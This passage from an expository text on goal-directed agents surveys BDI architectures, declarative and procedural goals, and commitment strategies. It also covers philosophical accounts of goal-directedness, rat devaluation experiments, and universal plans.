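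Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent should use the plans it has already adopted to limit its further reasoning. For example, someone who plans to attend a meeting doesn't keep weighing everything else she could do that afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of her day assuming she will be there. Her intentions are the parts that make up her adopted plans. They differ from the recipes in her plan library, which are methods she knows but may never use.

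An agent can adopt a plan without settling every detail. She can decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. Leaving these details open saves effort if circumstances change, and it also avoids unnecessary conflicts. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan to buy it, because she can use a credit card. She must fill in the missing steps by the time she needs them.

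In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues describe, a means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill gaps in the agent's partial plans. An opportunity analyser proposes other options when the environment changes, including ways to avoid new threats. A compatibility filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it may have to be imperfect. A "leaky" filter lets some incompatible options through, while a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones.

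The agent can still reconsider a plan under conditions listed in a filter override. Suppose the bar robot's battery runs low on the way to the bar. Going to the charger conflicts with fetching the bar, so the filter would normally reject it. If the override lists a low battery, the robot compares the two options and may still decide to fetch the bar first. Without an override, it never considers charging, even if charging would be better. Later experiments measured the trade-off between reconsidering so readily that plans help little and so reluctantly that the agent misses important changes.

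### The BDI cycle

The 1988 paper is a high-level specification, and a programmer could not run it as it stands. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give a short program for the main loop. The agent has separate data structures for its beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a queue of events. Its desires can be incompatible with one another. Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Update beliefs.** The agent takes in new events, such as sensor readings, and revises its beliefs accordingly.
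2. **Generate options.** It reads the event queue and lists the options that are open to it.
3. **Choose intentions.** It deliberates about the options, selects some of them and adds these to its intentions.
4. **Execute a step.** If one of its intentions calls for an action now, it performs that action.
5. **Reconsider.** It drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, as well as those that have become impossible.

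Rao and Georgeff's program starts with the options and collects external events after acting, but this order makes little difference because the loop repeats.

Suppose the robot has reached *M* when a sensor shows that the bar has moved. The robot replaces its belief about the bar's position, finds a plan for reaching the new position, adopts that plan and turns. Its goal throughout is to hold the bar.

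Only the fourth step can move the robot, since the others change only data structures. Even there, Rao and Georgeff treat each action as a single unit. "Drive to *M*" can be one action for the BDI program, although the motors need frequent corrections to keep the robot on course. A faster control loop can make these corrections without any information about why the robot is going to *M*. If deliberation takes two seconds, the loop can keep the robot on course during that time, but the robot may no longer need to reach *M*.

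Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their loop is idealised, because the proofs it requires are not computable in general. In the practical systems PRS and dMARS, beliefs are simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if". The programmer writes a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of these plans. When a plan's subgoal triggers another plan, the agent adds that plan to the stack. Such an agent selects and combines ready-made plans, whereas STRIPS searches for a new sequence of actions.

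This simpler design was fast enough for demanding applications. The OASIS system, which worked out the landing order for aircraft, was in trials at Sydney airport with live radar data and ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once. Rao and Georgeff also report that when developers of an air-combat simulation replaced FORTRAN rules with plans, the time to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that people could edit the plans easily, but it doesn't show that the agents reasoned about their goals, since a programmer can write a useful plan without describing the state it should bring about.

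### Goals as states and goals as tasks

A declarative goal describes a state, such as Holding(A). A procedural goal is only a call to a procedure, such as "fetch bar A", and the program doesn't specify what must be true once the robot has fetched the bar. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, calls declarative goals "goals-to-be" and procedural goals "goals-to-do".

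Many BDI languages have only procedural goals. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues report in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that BDI systems treat goals as events that trigger plans, and that the agent language 3APL defines a goal as a procedure. These languages use procedures because an agent that runs a ready-made one can avoid lengthy deliberation in a fast-changing environment. However, without a description of the desired state, the agent cannot check whether it has achieved the goal or whether the goal has become impossible, so it cannot properly carry out the last step of Rao and Georgeff's cycle. Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland also point out in *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents* that goals in Rao and Georgeff's logic must be a consistent set of desires, and a program cannot test the consistency of states that it does not describe.

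An agent labelled "BDI" is therefore not necessarily goal-directed in the sense used here. A skilled programmer can sometimes make up for what the language lacks. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge show in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* that patterns of plans in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, can define various types of declarative goal.

Procedural and declarative goals lead to different behavior when a plan succeeds but the goal is not achieved. Suppose someone moves the bar just before the robot closes its gripper, and the program counts the grab as complete once the gripper has closed. An agent with only a procedural goal has then finished its task, but an agent with the declarative goal Holding(A) checks its beliefs, finds that it is not holding the bar, and tries again.

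Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a hungry cat. The cat sees food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, someone moves the chair too far from the table. The plan has failed, but the cat still wants food, so it makes a new plan to reach the table by way of a shelf. It then finds food on the shelf, eats there, and abandons the rest of the plan because it has achieved its goal.

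From cases like these, they derive five properties that a rational agent's goals should have:

- **Persistent:** the agent keeps a goal until it succeeds or has a good reason to drop it.
- **Unachieved:** the agent drops a goal once the desired state holds, even if it is in the middle of a plan.
- **Possible:** the agent drops a goal that it can no longer achieve.
- **Consistent:** the agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time.
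- **Known:** the agent has a record of its goals and can therefore reason about how they interact.

The construct $\mathit{Goal}(s, P, f)$ combines the two kinds of goal. It means "achieve the state $s$ using the plans $P$, and fail if $f$ becomes true". The agent first checks $s$ and $f$, and does nothing further if either holds. Otherwise, it starts on $P$ and stops as soon as $s$ or $f$ becomes true. If $P$ ends before then, the agent tries again.

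This rule makes the agent persist, but it does not guarantee success. If neither $s$ nor $f$ ever becomes true, the agent carries on indefinitely. A robot with a broken gripper can give up if $f$ is "the gripper is broken", but its programmer has to foresee the problem, just as a T-R programmer does. Both formulas refer to the agent's beliefs, so a faulty sensor could make the robot believe it was holding the bar and drop the goal too early. Winikoff and colleagues proved that their rules have the intended properties and built a prototype interpreter, but they did not compare it with a purely procedural system on any task.

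### The GOAL language

An explicit goal does not have to come with a planner. In GOAL, the programming language that de Boer and colleagues designed, an agent has a belief base, a goal base and a set of conditional actions. The conditions can refer to beliefs and goals. de Boer and colleagues describe an agent that buys books online, with rules such as these:

- If the agent believes it is on a book's page and has the goal of having bought that book, it may put the book in its shopping cart.
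- If it believes the book is in the cart and has the goal of having bought it, it may pay.

The user gives the agent the goal of having bought two particular books. This implies having bought each one, so the goal base also contains the two separate purchases as goals. When the agent believes it has bought the first book, it drops the goal for that book, and the rules no longer apply to that book. The agent keeps the combined goal until it has both. The program does not fix the order in which the agent buys the books or whether it pays for them together.

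This agent is goal-directed because it uses a representation of its goal to choose what to do, but it doesn't work out the effects of a sequence of actions in advance. The programmer has already decided which action is useful in which situation, much as in a T-R program. Winikoff and colleagues consider this a weakness because GOAL's plans cannot contain sequences and can only be reactive.

The two groups also disagree about consistency. In GOAL, each goal must be consistent by itself, but an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, because it can achieve one after the other. Winikoff and colleagues require consistency among all the goals that an agent is pursuing at the same time. A GOAL agent cannot achieve two conflicting goals at once either, so the disagreement is about whether an agent should be able to keep a goal in its goal base while it waits for a chance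 to pursue it. Researchers had introduced so many variants of goals that *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) proposed a unifying framework for them.

### When to give up a goal

A commitment strategy determines how long an agent keeps a goal. Sardina and Padgham describe three in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it considers impossible. An open-minded agent drops a goal in either case, or when the reason for having it no longer applies.

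Suppose the robot wants bar A to complete a triangle. If someone takes the bar out of the building for good, a blindly committed robot continues to pursue it, while the other two give up. If another robot completes the triangle with a different bar, the single-minded robot still fetches bar A, because it can. The open-minded robot stops because it no longer needs the bar. (The terms vary: Winikoff and colleagues use "open minded" for an agent that drops impossible goals, which is what most others call single-minded.)

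It is also ambiguous whether an agent drops a goal when it stops believing the goal is possible, or only when it believes the goal is impossible. *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* (Khan, 2007) describes a single-minded agent as one that keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer believes that it might succeed. A robot that has lost sight of the bar might have no belief either way, in which case it would give up under this definition but continue if it had to believe the goal was impossible.

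GOAL uses blind commitment by default, but a programmer can override this with a drop action, which removes every goal that implies the dropped goal. For example, if the shopping agent drops the goal of having bought the first book, it also loses the goal of having bought both, but it keeps the goal of having bought the second.

In OASIS, the agent responsible for the landing order is single-minded. It keeps the order until it believes all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. A change in the wind might make a different order better, but does not by itself make the agent recalculate. Under classical decision theory, the agent should recalculate the whole sequence after any such change. Keeping the existing order saves computation and gives controllers a more stable schedule, but the agent may miss an improvement. Rao and Georgeff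 leave the choice of strategy for each agent to the designer.

### Dropping a subgoal

The three strategies are less helpful when one goal serves another. Sardina and Padgham give the example of a thirsty agent who decides to buy a can of soda. The shop is out of soda but has bottled water. She should drop the subgoal of buying soda and buy water, while keeping the goal of quenching her thirst.

Existing languages could make an agent give up on a goal too soon or pursue it for too long. AgentSpeak allows an agent to drop an entire intention as soon as it cannot take the next step, so a thirsty agent might give up on getting a drink. In CANPLAN, an extension of the language that Winikoff and colleagues designed, the same agent might wait indefinitely for a soda delivery.

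None of the three commitment strategies solves the problem if the agent applies it only to the soda. A blindly committed agent keeps the subgoal because she has not bought any soda. A single-minded agent may keep it too, because a delivery is still possible. Even an open-minded agent has no reason to drop it, since she is still thirsty. She should switch plans because another plan would serve the same higher goal, and she can only recognise this if she knows what the soda was for.

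Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, stores this connection. While the agent carries out one plan for a goal, it keeps a list of the alternatives. If the current plan cannot continue and an alternative can, the agent switches. If none can, it keeps the current plan and waits. In the example, the agent switches to water, but if the shop had no water either, she might wait for soda. The goal of quenching her thirst would still end if she found something to drink on the way.

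### Reasoning about several goals

An agent with explicit goals can also reason about which goals to have and in what order to pursue them, which researchers call goal reasoning. It can use this reasoning to detect conflicts before starting on a new goal. Winikoff and colleagues propose that the agent identify each goal's necessary subgoals, which appear in every plan for the goal, and its possible subgoals, which appear in at least one. If two goals have necessary subgoals that conflict, the agent has to choose between the goals. If no possible subgoals conflict, it can pursue both freely. Otherwise, it has to choose its plans carefully.

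For example, a cat might want to eat and to scratch the table, with food both on the table and on a shelf. It can do both at once if it eats at the table, but not if it eats on the shelf. A procedural agent that picked the shelf plan could not foresee this conflict.

An agent that compares subgoals only in pairs can miss conflicts when the subgoals use up a shared resource. Suppose an agent has 50 units of energy, a new goal requires 20, and an existing goal has two necessary subgoals that require 25 each. The new goal is compatible with either subgoal alone, because each pair requires 45 units. But all three require 70, so the agent has to add up the requirements of the whole existing goal to detect the conflict.

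An agent can use the same reasoning to find goals that help each other. If trips to the beach and to a garage both require petrol, one stop serves both. The cost of a goal can also depend on what the agent already intends to do. Someone with a flight to catch might have to pay for a taxi if she first attends a meeting at the university, but a meeting at the airport costs her little extra because she is going there anyway. Winikoff and colleagues use these methods to illustrate what explicit goals make possible, and do not give a complete procedure for resolving conflicts.

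If an agent cannot pursue all its goals at once, it needs an order in which to consider them. In *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, Fisher represents each goal as a formula of temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. For example, $\Diamond\,\mathit{paper\_completed}$ means that the paper will be complete at some future moment. The agent keeps a list of such goals, normally with the oldest first. At each moment, it goes through the list and tries to make each goal true if doing so is consistent with its rules and the goals it has already accepted for that moment. Goals that it does not make true stay on the list.

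Suppose the first two goals on a robot's list are to be at the charger and to be at the bar. It cannot be in both places at once, so the first goal gets priority. If the battery is low, the robot can move the charger goal to the top of the list. Fisher treats this reordering as the agent's deliberation. The method is simple, but the program sometimes has to return to an earlier choice and try a different one. It can do this while it is still constructing a sequence of states, but a robot cannot undo a movement in this way once it has moved.

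An agent can also suspend a goal. In PRS and dMARS, an agent can have several intention stacks and can run them in parallel, put them in order, or suspend one until some condition holds. Each stack records where the agent was in its plan. If the goal is declarative, the agent can also check on its return whether the goal has already been achieved, because someone else may have finished the job in the meantime.

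Finally, an agent can form new goals. CANPLAN2 has a motivation library of rules that link beliefs to possible goals. In one example, a cleaning robot that believes the room is dirty and that it is not busy may adopt the goal of making the room clean. It drops this goal if it succeeds or if other work comes up. The rule resembles a line of a T-R program, except that its result is a goal, and the robot must still choose how to achieve it. The robot decides when to pursue a clean room, but the programmer has decided in advance that the goal is worth pursuing. CANPLAN2 also prevents the robot from adopting a goal for which it has no relevant plan.

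## Does a control loop represent its goal?

A goal-directed agent represents its goal explicitly and uses that representation to choose what to do. The first condition of the bar program describes the goal, but it is unclear whether the program uses this description in the sense the definition requires. One way to test this is to change the goal and leave everything else the same.

Suppose a programmer replaces $K_1$, "the robot is holding the bar", with "the bar is against the wall", and leaves the other five rules unchanged. The robot still turns, drives to the midline, approaches the bar and closes its gripper. At that point $K_1$ is false, but condition 2 is true because the bar is still within reach and straight ahead. The robot therefore keeps trying to grab a bar it already has and never heads for the wall.

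In the bar program, the stated goal determines only when the robot stops, and the five lower rules determine its entire route.

*Goto(loc)* is harder to classify. The location appears in two of its conditions, so it affects both where the robot stops and which action it takes on the way. But the robot only compares *loc* with its own position and heading, and does no reasoning about it. *Goto* therefore meets the definition of a goal-directed agent, because it uses a stored goal to choose its actions, and that of a goal-oriented agent, because it does not reason about the end state. The two kinds of agent overlap, so asking which operations an agent can perform on its goal is more informative than assigning it to one kind.

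### What an agent can do with its goal

A thermostat can keep a house between 70°F and 74°F without representing the current temperature as a number. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one made from two thin strips of different metals welded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm up, so the welded strip bends, and at a certain curvature it trips the switch for the heater or the air conditioner. If the thermostat has a dial, turning it moves the points at which the switches trip, which gives the device a new target.

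The table compares five agents by what they can do with a goal without help from a person or another program.

| Agent | Test whether the goal holds | Receive a new goal | Compare two goals | Drop an unachieved goal | Plan from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | Yes, through a switch | Another temperature | No | No | No |
| Bar program | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Goto(loc)* | Yes | Another location | No | No | No |
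| Procedural BDI agent | No | Another task in its plan library | Only as tasks to put in order | Yes | No |
| STRIPS planner | Yes, by proof | Any state it can describe | Only with an added routine | Only with an added routine | Yes |

These agents cannot be ranked on a single scale, because each lacks an ability that another has. The bar program can recognise success but cannot give up. A procedural BDI agent can give up, but it has no description of success to check. The planner can work out how to reach a state it has never been given before, but on its own it has no rule for giving up. An engineer who asks only whether an agent "has goals" will miss these differences, which determine what the agent will do when a task becomes impossible or someone changes the order.

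Planning is the most demanding of the five operations because it depends on the internal structure of the goal. The planner can match Holding(A) against the effects of grabbing because both are formulas built from the same parts. It can also replace A with B and plan again. A thermostat's setting has no parts to match or replace. The room can only be too warm, too cold or neither, and the thermostat's wiring already connects each case to a response.

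For Castelfranchi, an internal set point, the target value in a feedback controller, can count as a goal, since a representation does not have to be a proposition. This view leaves open whether the agent can reason about the goal.

### Functions, expectations and true goals

Castelfranchi (2022) distinguishes three ways behaviour can serve an end. They differ in whether the agent represents the end and, if so, when it uses that representation.

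Some behaviour has a function that no one represents. Its effect makes it more likely to continue or recur. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down in the water each day in response to the light. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, suggests that they benefit from something that varies with the light, such as safety from predators. Natural selection can favour plankton that move this way even if nothing inside them represents a predator.

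An anticipatory classifier includes a representation of a result. Its form is

$$\text{condition} \rightarrow \text{action} + \text{expectation}.$$

When a driver brakes automatically, they expect the car to slow down. If it does, the success strengthens the rule linking the condition to braking, and if it doesn't, the driver registers a failure. The condition triggers the braking, and the expectation, though it is about the future, only accompanies it.

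A true goal reverses the order. The agent first compares the goal with the world and, if they differ, searches for or activates an action that would remove the difference. Castelfranchi calls this processing top-down because it runs from the goal to the action. He takes the model from the TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit") unit of the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram.

A T-R program shares something with both mechanisms. Its rules link conditions to actions, as classifiers do, and the regression property assigns each action a normal result that could serve as the expectation. However, the rule $K_i \rightarrow a_i$ does not contain that result. The programmer needed to know that grabbing should lead to holding the bar, but the robot has no record of it. A robot with a broken gripper keeps grabbing because it cannot detect that an expected result has failed to appear. A programmer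 could add the expectation, for example by giving each rule a result and a time limit. The robot could then detect the failure but would still need a way to respond to it.

The program's test of its goal also resembles Castelfranchi's account of a true goal. In Castelfranchi's 2011 slides, a satisfied goal leads to inaction and an unsatisfied one to action, which is how the first rule of every T-R program works. But the bar program then selects its action as a classifier would. Once the robot has found that it is not holding the bar, it goes down a list of rules until it reaches one whose condition fits the state of the world. It does not look for an action that would remove the mismatch between that state and its goal, as a goal-driven agent would.

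People combine the mechanisms too, according to Castelfranchi. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light. An experienced driver stops automatically, but has to decide again if an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. Even a deliberate act depends on automatic parts. Someone who intends to open a door does not separately intend to bend each finger. Castelfranchi describes a continuum with BDI-style intentions at the top and automatic classifiers at the bottom.

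Castelfranchi's distinctions are useful for analysing a program, because a reader can check whether the program contains an expectation and where it uses its goal. They are harder to apply to animals, whose mechanisms are hidden. The 2022 paper includes no experiment of its own to distinguish an expectation from a goal, and he presents it as work in progress.

### Systems that tend towards an end state

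Another tradition, the systems view, ignores internal representations and looks only at how a system behaves. It grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave it two main criteria. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same end state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state.

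A standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90%. If it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. The bar robot also meets both criteria.

Like a control loop, a marble in a bowl settles into a steady state. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone pushes it away, it returns. Many physical systems do the same, but very few of them seem to have goals. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel himself accepted that if all these systems counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

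Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau considers several versions of this condition and related ones, and constructs a counterexample to each:

- **The system depends on at least two independent variables.** So does a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
- **At least two independent forces return the system to its end state.** Gravity and a magnet can both pull a steel pendulum back to the centre.
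- **Those forces work in coordination.** This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the state of the blood.
- **The balance comes from the way the system is built.** A governor regulates the speed of a steam engine only while it is connected to the engine. But a bowl also has to be intact to return the marble to the bottom.
- **The causal connection is complex and indirect.** One can make a pendulum as complicated as one likes, for instance by letting the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control its length.

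Bedau concludes that no amount of added complexity turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system. He proposes that a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl lacks value because it does no one any good. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked the same way, the movement would benefit the animal and have a purpose, even though the physics would be unchanged.

Value may be part of what makes behaviour purposeful. It explains why a governor seems to have a purpose and a pendulum does not, but it does not help to classify robots. A thermostat and a planner that keep the same house warm benefit its occupants equally, even though only the planner can reason about the temperature. A planner mistakenly told to build a tower that nobody wants still works backward from that goal, so an agent can represent a goal that has no value to anyone.

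Some philosophers avoid the conflict by distinguishing implicit from explicit goal-directedness. Implicit goal-directedness is purely causal, and a system has it if it converges on an end state across a range of starting points and disturbances. Explicit goal-directedness requires a representation of the end state. A system can have either property without the other. A thermostat converges on a temperature without an explicit goal in this sense. An inventor can work for years on a perpetual-motion machine, but the laws of physics prevent her from converging on a working one, so it is her goal only because she represents it.

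Implicit goals are hard to identify because behaviour rarely picks out a single end state. Whenever the bar robot succeeds, it ends up holding the bar, beside the bar and with its gripper closed, and an observer could take any of these as the goal. Okasha regards this as the basic weakness of the systems view, and adds the case of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The fish's journey still seems to have a goal, although there is no longer a state for it to reach. He finds it more promising to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Such a system could work by comparing this inner state with its actual state and then changing the actual state. The inner state need not be conscious, so this description fits *goto* well.

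The ethologist David McFarland proposed three classes instead of two. A goal-achieving system recognises its goal on reaching it, but its surroundings largely determine how it gets there. A goal-seeking system, such as the marble, tends towards an end state that it does not represent. A goal-directed system has an explicit representation of its goal that directs its behaviour. The bar program recognises its goal on arrival, but its own rules steer it there, so it combines features of the first two classes. *Goto* arguably belongs in the third, though that depends on whether a single stored location, about the simplest possible candidate, counts as an explicit representation.

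McFarland doubted that scientists needed the third class for animals. He set out this position in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), where the philosopher Alan Montefiore replied that no one can explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts. Okasha reports that McFarland extended his doubt to people and thought natural selection had deluded us into believing we have goals, apparently because he did not believe in mental representations. Whatever its merits for brains, this view has little force against a planner, because an engineer can find the goal formula in the planner's memory, change it, and watch the plan change.

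### Knowledge that designers ascribe to a machine

An engineer who finds no such formula may still have good reason to describe the machine in terms of knowledge and goals. In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed situated automata, machines whose designers describe them in a logic of knowledge but which do not manipulate logical formulas when they run. Their definition concerns the relation between the machine and its environment. A machine in internal state $s$ knows that $p$ if

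$$p \text{ is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state } s.$$

Suppose a robot has a single bit of memory that is 1 only when its bumper is touching a wall. By this definition, the robot knows that it is at a wall whenever the bit is 1. It does not store this fact as a sentence, and it has no program that could combine such sentences. The designer does the reasoning in logic, and a compiler translates the resulting specification into a circuit.

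In Kaelbling's language Gapps, the designer wrote a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and a compiler turned them into a program that linked inputs directly to actions. The goal was an explicit symbolic statement during design, but the finished machine did not reason with it. A T-R program is developed in a similar way, except that Nilsson's programmer did by hand some of the work that the Gapps compiler did.

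The definition lets designers state precisely what information a circuit carries and prove that it carries it. But if $p$ is true in every situation compatible with the machine's state, so is everything that follows logically from $p$. The one-bit robot therefore "knows" every logical consequence of being at a wall, including ones that no one could compute. What it knows also depends on its surroundings. If someone moves the robot to a building where furniture can press the bumper, the same bit no longer guarantees that there is a wall, although nothing inside the robot has changed. Agents in every row of the table above can have knowledge in this sense, so it cannot show which of them can reason about their goals.

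### Two players that make the same moves

An observer who sees only what an agent does cannot always tell whether it is reasoning about its goal. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the rules to search for the best move from the current position with minimax, which looks ahead through the possible continuations and assumes that the opponent will also play as well as possible. The other looks up the position in a table that lists the right move for each one. The two programs play identically, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching any number of ordinary games.

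Then someone reverses the rules, so that a player who gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, because it works out its moves from the new rules. The program with the table keeps making lines of three and loses to almost anyone. For Shah, we attribute a goal to an agent so that we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve the goal.

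The test works only because the searching program receives the new rules. Without them, it would keep trying to get three in a row and lose as well. A larger table could also pass this particular test if it had separate entries for the ordinary and reversed games. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a cross or a nought, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions, and the second set of entries would only double the table's size.

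Passing with a table becomes harder as the range of tests grows. Tic-tac-toe has eight possible lines of three. If the rules can specify which lines count, and whether completing one wins or loses, there are $2^8 \times 2 = 512$ versions of the game. A table with an entry for every position in every version would need about ten million entries, while the searching program would not need to change. Behaviour can therefore be evidence of reasoning if the tests are varied enough and the observer has some idea of how much the agent can store. It cannot be proof, because for any finite set of tests, some table passes them all.

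Some people dispute that the internal difference matters. *three levels of motivation* considers a tic-tac-toe player whose maker worked through every game and hard-coded the responses. The essay argues that if the player does well enough, the best description is still that it optimises its performance at tic-tac-toe. That description is sensible for predicting its next move in an ordinary game, but it would mislead someone who wanted to predict what the player would do after a change in the rules.

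A reader of Shah's essay raised a different objection, that producing the table may itself require goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that a goal determines which of the possible tables is the right one, but replied that this goal does not have to be inside the player. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, makes a more general version of the point. An agent that is well adapted to its usual setting can seem to deliberate without having the machinery to do so, because the process that produced it has already done enough slow "deliberation" to find the useful behaviour and turn it into a reflex.

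Spiders of the genus *Portia* seem to plan their routes, but Okasha reports experiments in which they turned out to use a rule of thumb. When an obstacle separates such a spider from its prey, it appears to study the ground and then takes a detour, even if it loses sight of the prey on the way. At each moment, which way it moves depends on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. The spider runs something very like a control loop, using a rule supplied by evolution that usually produces a good route.

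Sourbut's quotation marks around "deliberation" matter because natural selection does not reason over a model. It produces variants, and the environment eliminates most of them. A T-R programmer, however, does reason from the goal to the rules. In both cases, the situations an agent can handle depend on those the earlier process covered, which is why the bar program copes with a stolen bar but not with a broken gripper.

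Many agents fall between the two tic-tac-toe players. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares Shah's distinction with one that psychologists make. It prompted a discussion of a program that escapes a maze by always following the right-hand wall. The program has no map, but it works in any maze without detached walls, so it generalises better than a table of moves for one maze. One participant thought the program somewhat goal-directed and preferred to speak of a continuous spectrum. Like *goto*, the program handles many versions of one kind of problem without reasoning about the goal.

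### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with animals. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it. Alternatively, earlier rewards may have created a habit, so that the sight of the lever is enough to make the rat press. The rat presses in either case while the food remains attractive, so experimenters change the food's value to find out which explanation is right.

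*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, a 1981 paper by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, reports such an experiment. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then devalued the pellets for one group by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, after they ate pellets. Rats in the comparison group also ate pellets and became ill, but at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced pellets.

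The design depends on withholding the pellets in the final stage. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could learn from tasting them that pressing now had a bad result, which would weaken even a simple habit. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. The rats with the aversion pressed less than the comparison group, and illness alone cannot explain the difference because both groups had been ill.

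The finding also bears on Castelfranchi's distinction. In an anticipatory classifier, the sight of the lever would trigger pressing, and the expectation of a pellet would matter only afterwards, when the rat found out whether that expectation was correct. Such a rat should begin the test by pressing as much as before, whereas a rat that considers the pellet's current value before acting should press less from the start.

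Okasha describes two criteria that Dickinson later drew from this line of work. A goal-directed action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to the causal relation between the action and the outcome. If food suddenly stops depending on one action and starts depending on another, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha considers the causal criterion too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn this way. He also doubts that any behavioural test can be fully explicit, because the link between representations and behaviour is too indirect.

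Devaluation tests only indirectly whether an agent represents its goal. A T-R robot running the bar program will fetch bar A even if the triangle that needed it is already complete, but so will a planner whose only goal is Holding(A). The planner would pass the test only with an open-minded commitment strategy, which ties a goal to the reason for having it. A T-R robot can also pass if a higher-level program calls the bar program only while the triangle is incomplete. An agent's response to devaluation therefore depends on whether it connects the outcome to some further purpose, which is different from representing the outcome.

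Rats do not always pass this test, and Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on the amount of training. He trained some rats until they had made 100 rewarded presses and others until they had made 500, then devalued the pellets. In the final test, the rats with less training pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value, while those with more training pressed about as much. The usual interpretation is that their pressing began as a goal-directed action and became a habit with practice.

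It is much less certain that this happens in people, at least within the time an experiment allows. Many studies had induced habits in rats by overtraining them, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to induce habits experimentally in people. An earlier study had found the effect in people, but several attempts to replicate it failed, according to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. That paper describes a game-like mobile app that people used in daily life, and reports that longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged users were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more training and more rewards.

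Researchers have also tried changing the effect of the action instead of the value of the outcome. In a contingency test, a response that used to produce the reward now prevents it, and someone acting from habit should keep responding. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this test did not reveal the expected habits either.

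These failures could mean that people form habits more slowly than rats, or that the tests are poor at detecting habits in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that goal-directed actions can also look like habits if the experimenter does not devalue the outcome enough. A participant who still wants the reward has reason to keep responding. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that the participant no longer wants the reward, as Adams and Dickinson did by measuring how many pellets their rats ate.

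## Can a reactive program be ready for every situation?

The bar program uses only six rules to give its robot a useful action from any starting position in open space. In the late 1980s, researchers began to argue about whether a program of manageable size could contain a useful action for every situation an agent might meet.

### Schoppers's proposal

Programmers at the time wrote reactive robot behaviour by hand. Marcel Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed generating it with a planner instead. Unlike STRIPS, Schoppers's planner is given a goal but no starting state. It also has no information about what will happen on the way, so it cannot choose a fixed sequence of actions. It uses descriptions of the available actions to work out a reaction for each situation it anticipates, and the environment's behaviour determines which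 reactions the robot uses. Schoppers called this set of reactions a universal plan and claimed that it compactly represents every classical plan for its goal.

His example was a blocks world, a simple test domain in which a robot stacks blocks on a table. He added a baby who knocks the blocks over or moves them. A robot following a fixed sequence of actions has to replan each time the baby interferes, whereas a robot with a universal plan looks up what to do in the new situation and carries on.

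### Ginsberg's count

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg attacked the claim that universal plans are compact. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions. The agent must be able to perform a primitive action immediately, so "work out what to do next" does not count as one. Ginsberg asked whether an agent could store the whole function explicitly.

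The simplest way to store it is a table with one line per situation. If the agent senses $n$ independent yes-or-no features, the table needs $2^n$ lines. For 30 features that is

$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824,$$

or about 1.07 billion. At one byte per line, the table takes up about a gigabyte, which is an ordinary amount of memory today. But every extra feature doubles it, and a table for 60 features would take up more than a billion gigabytes.

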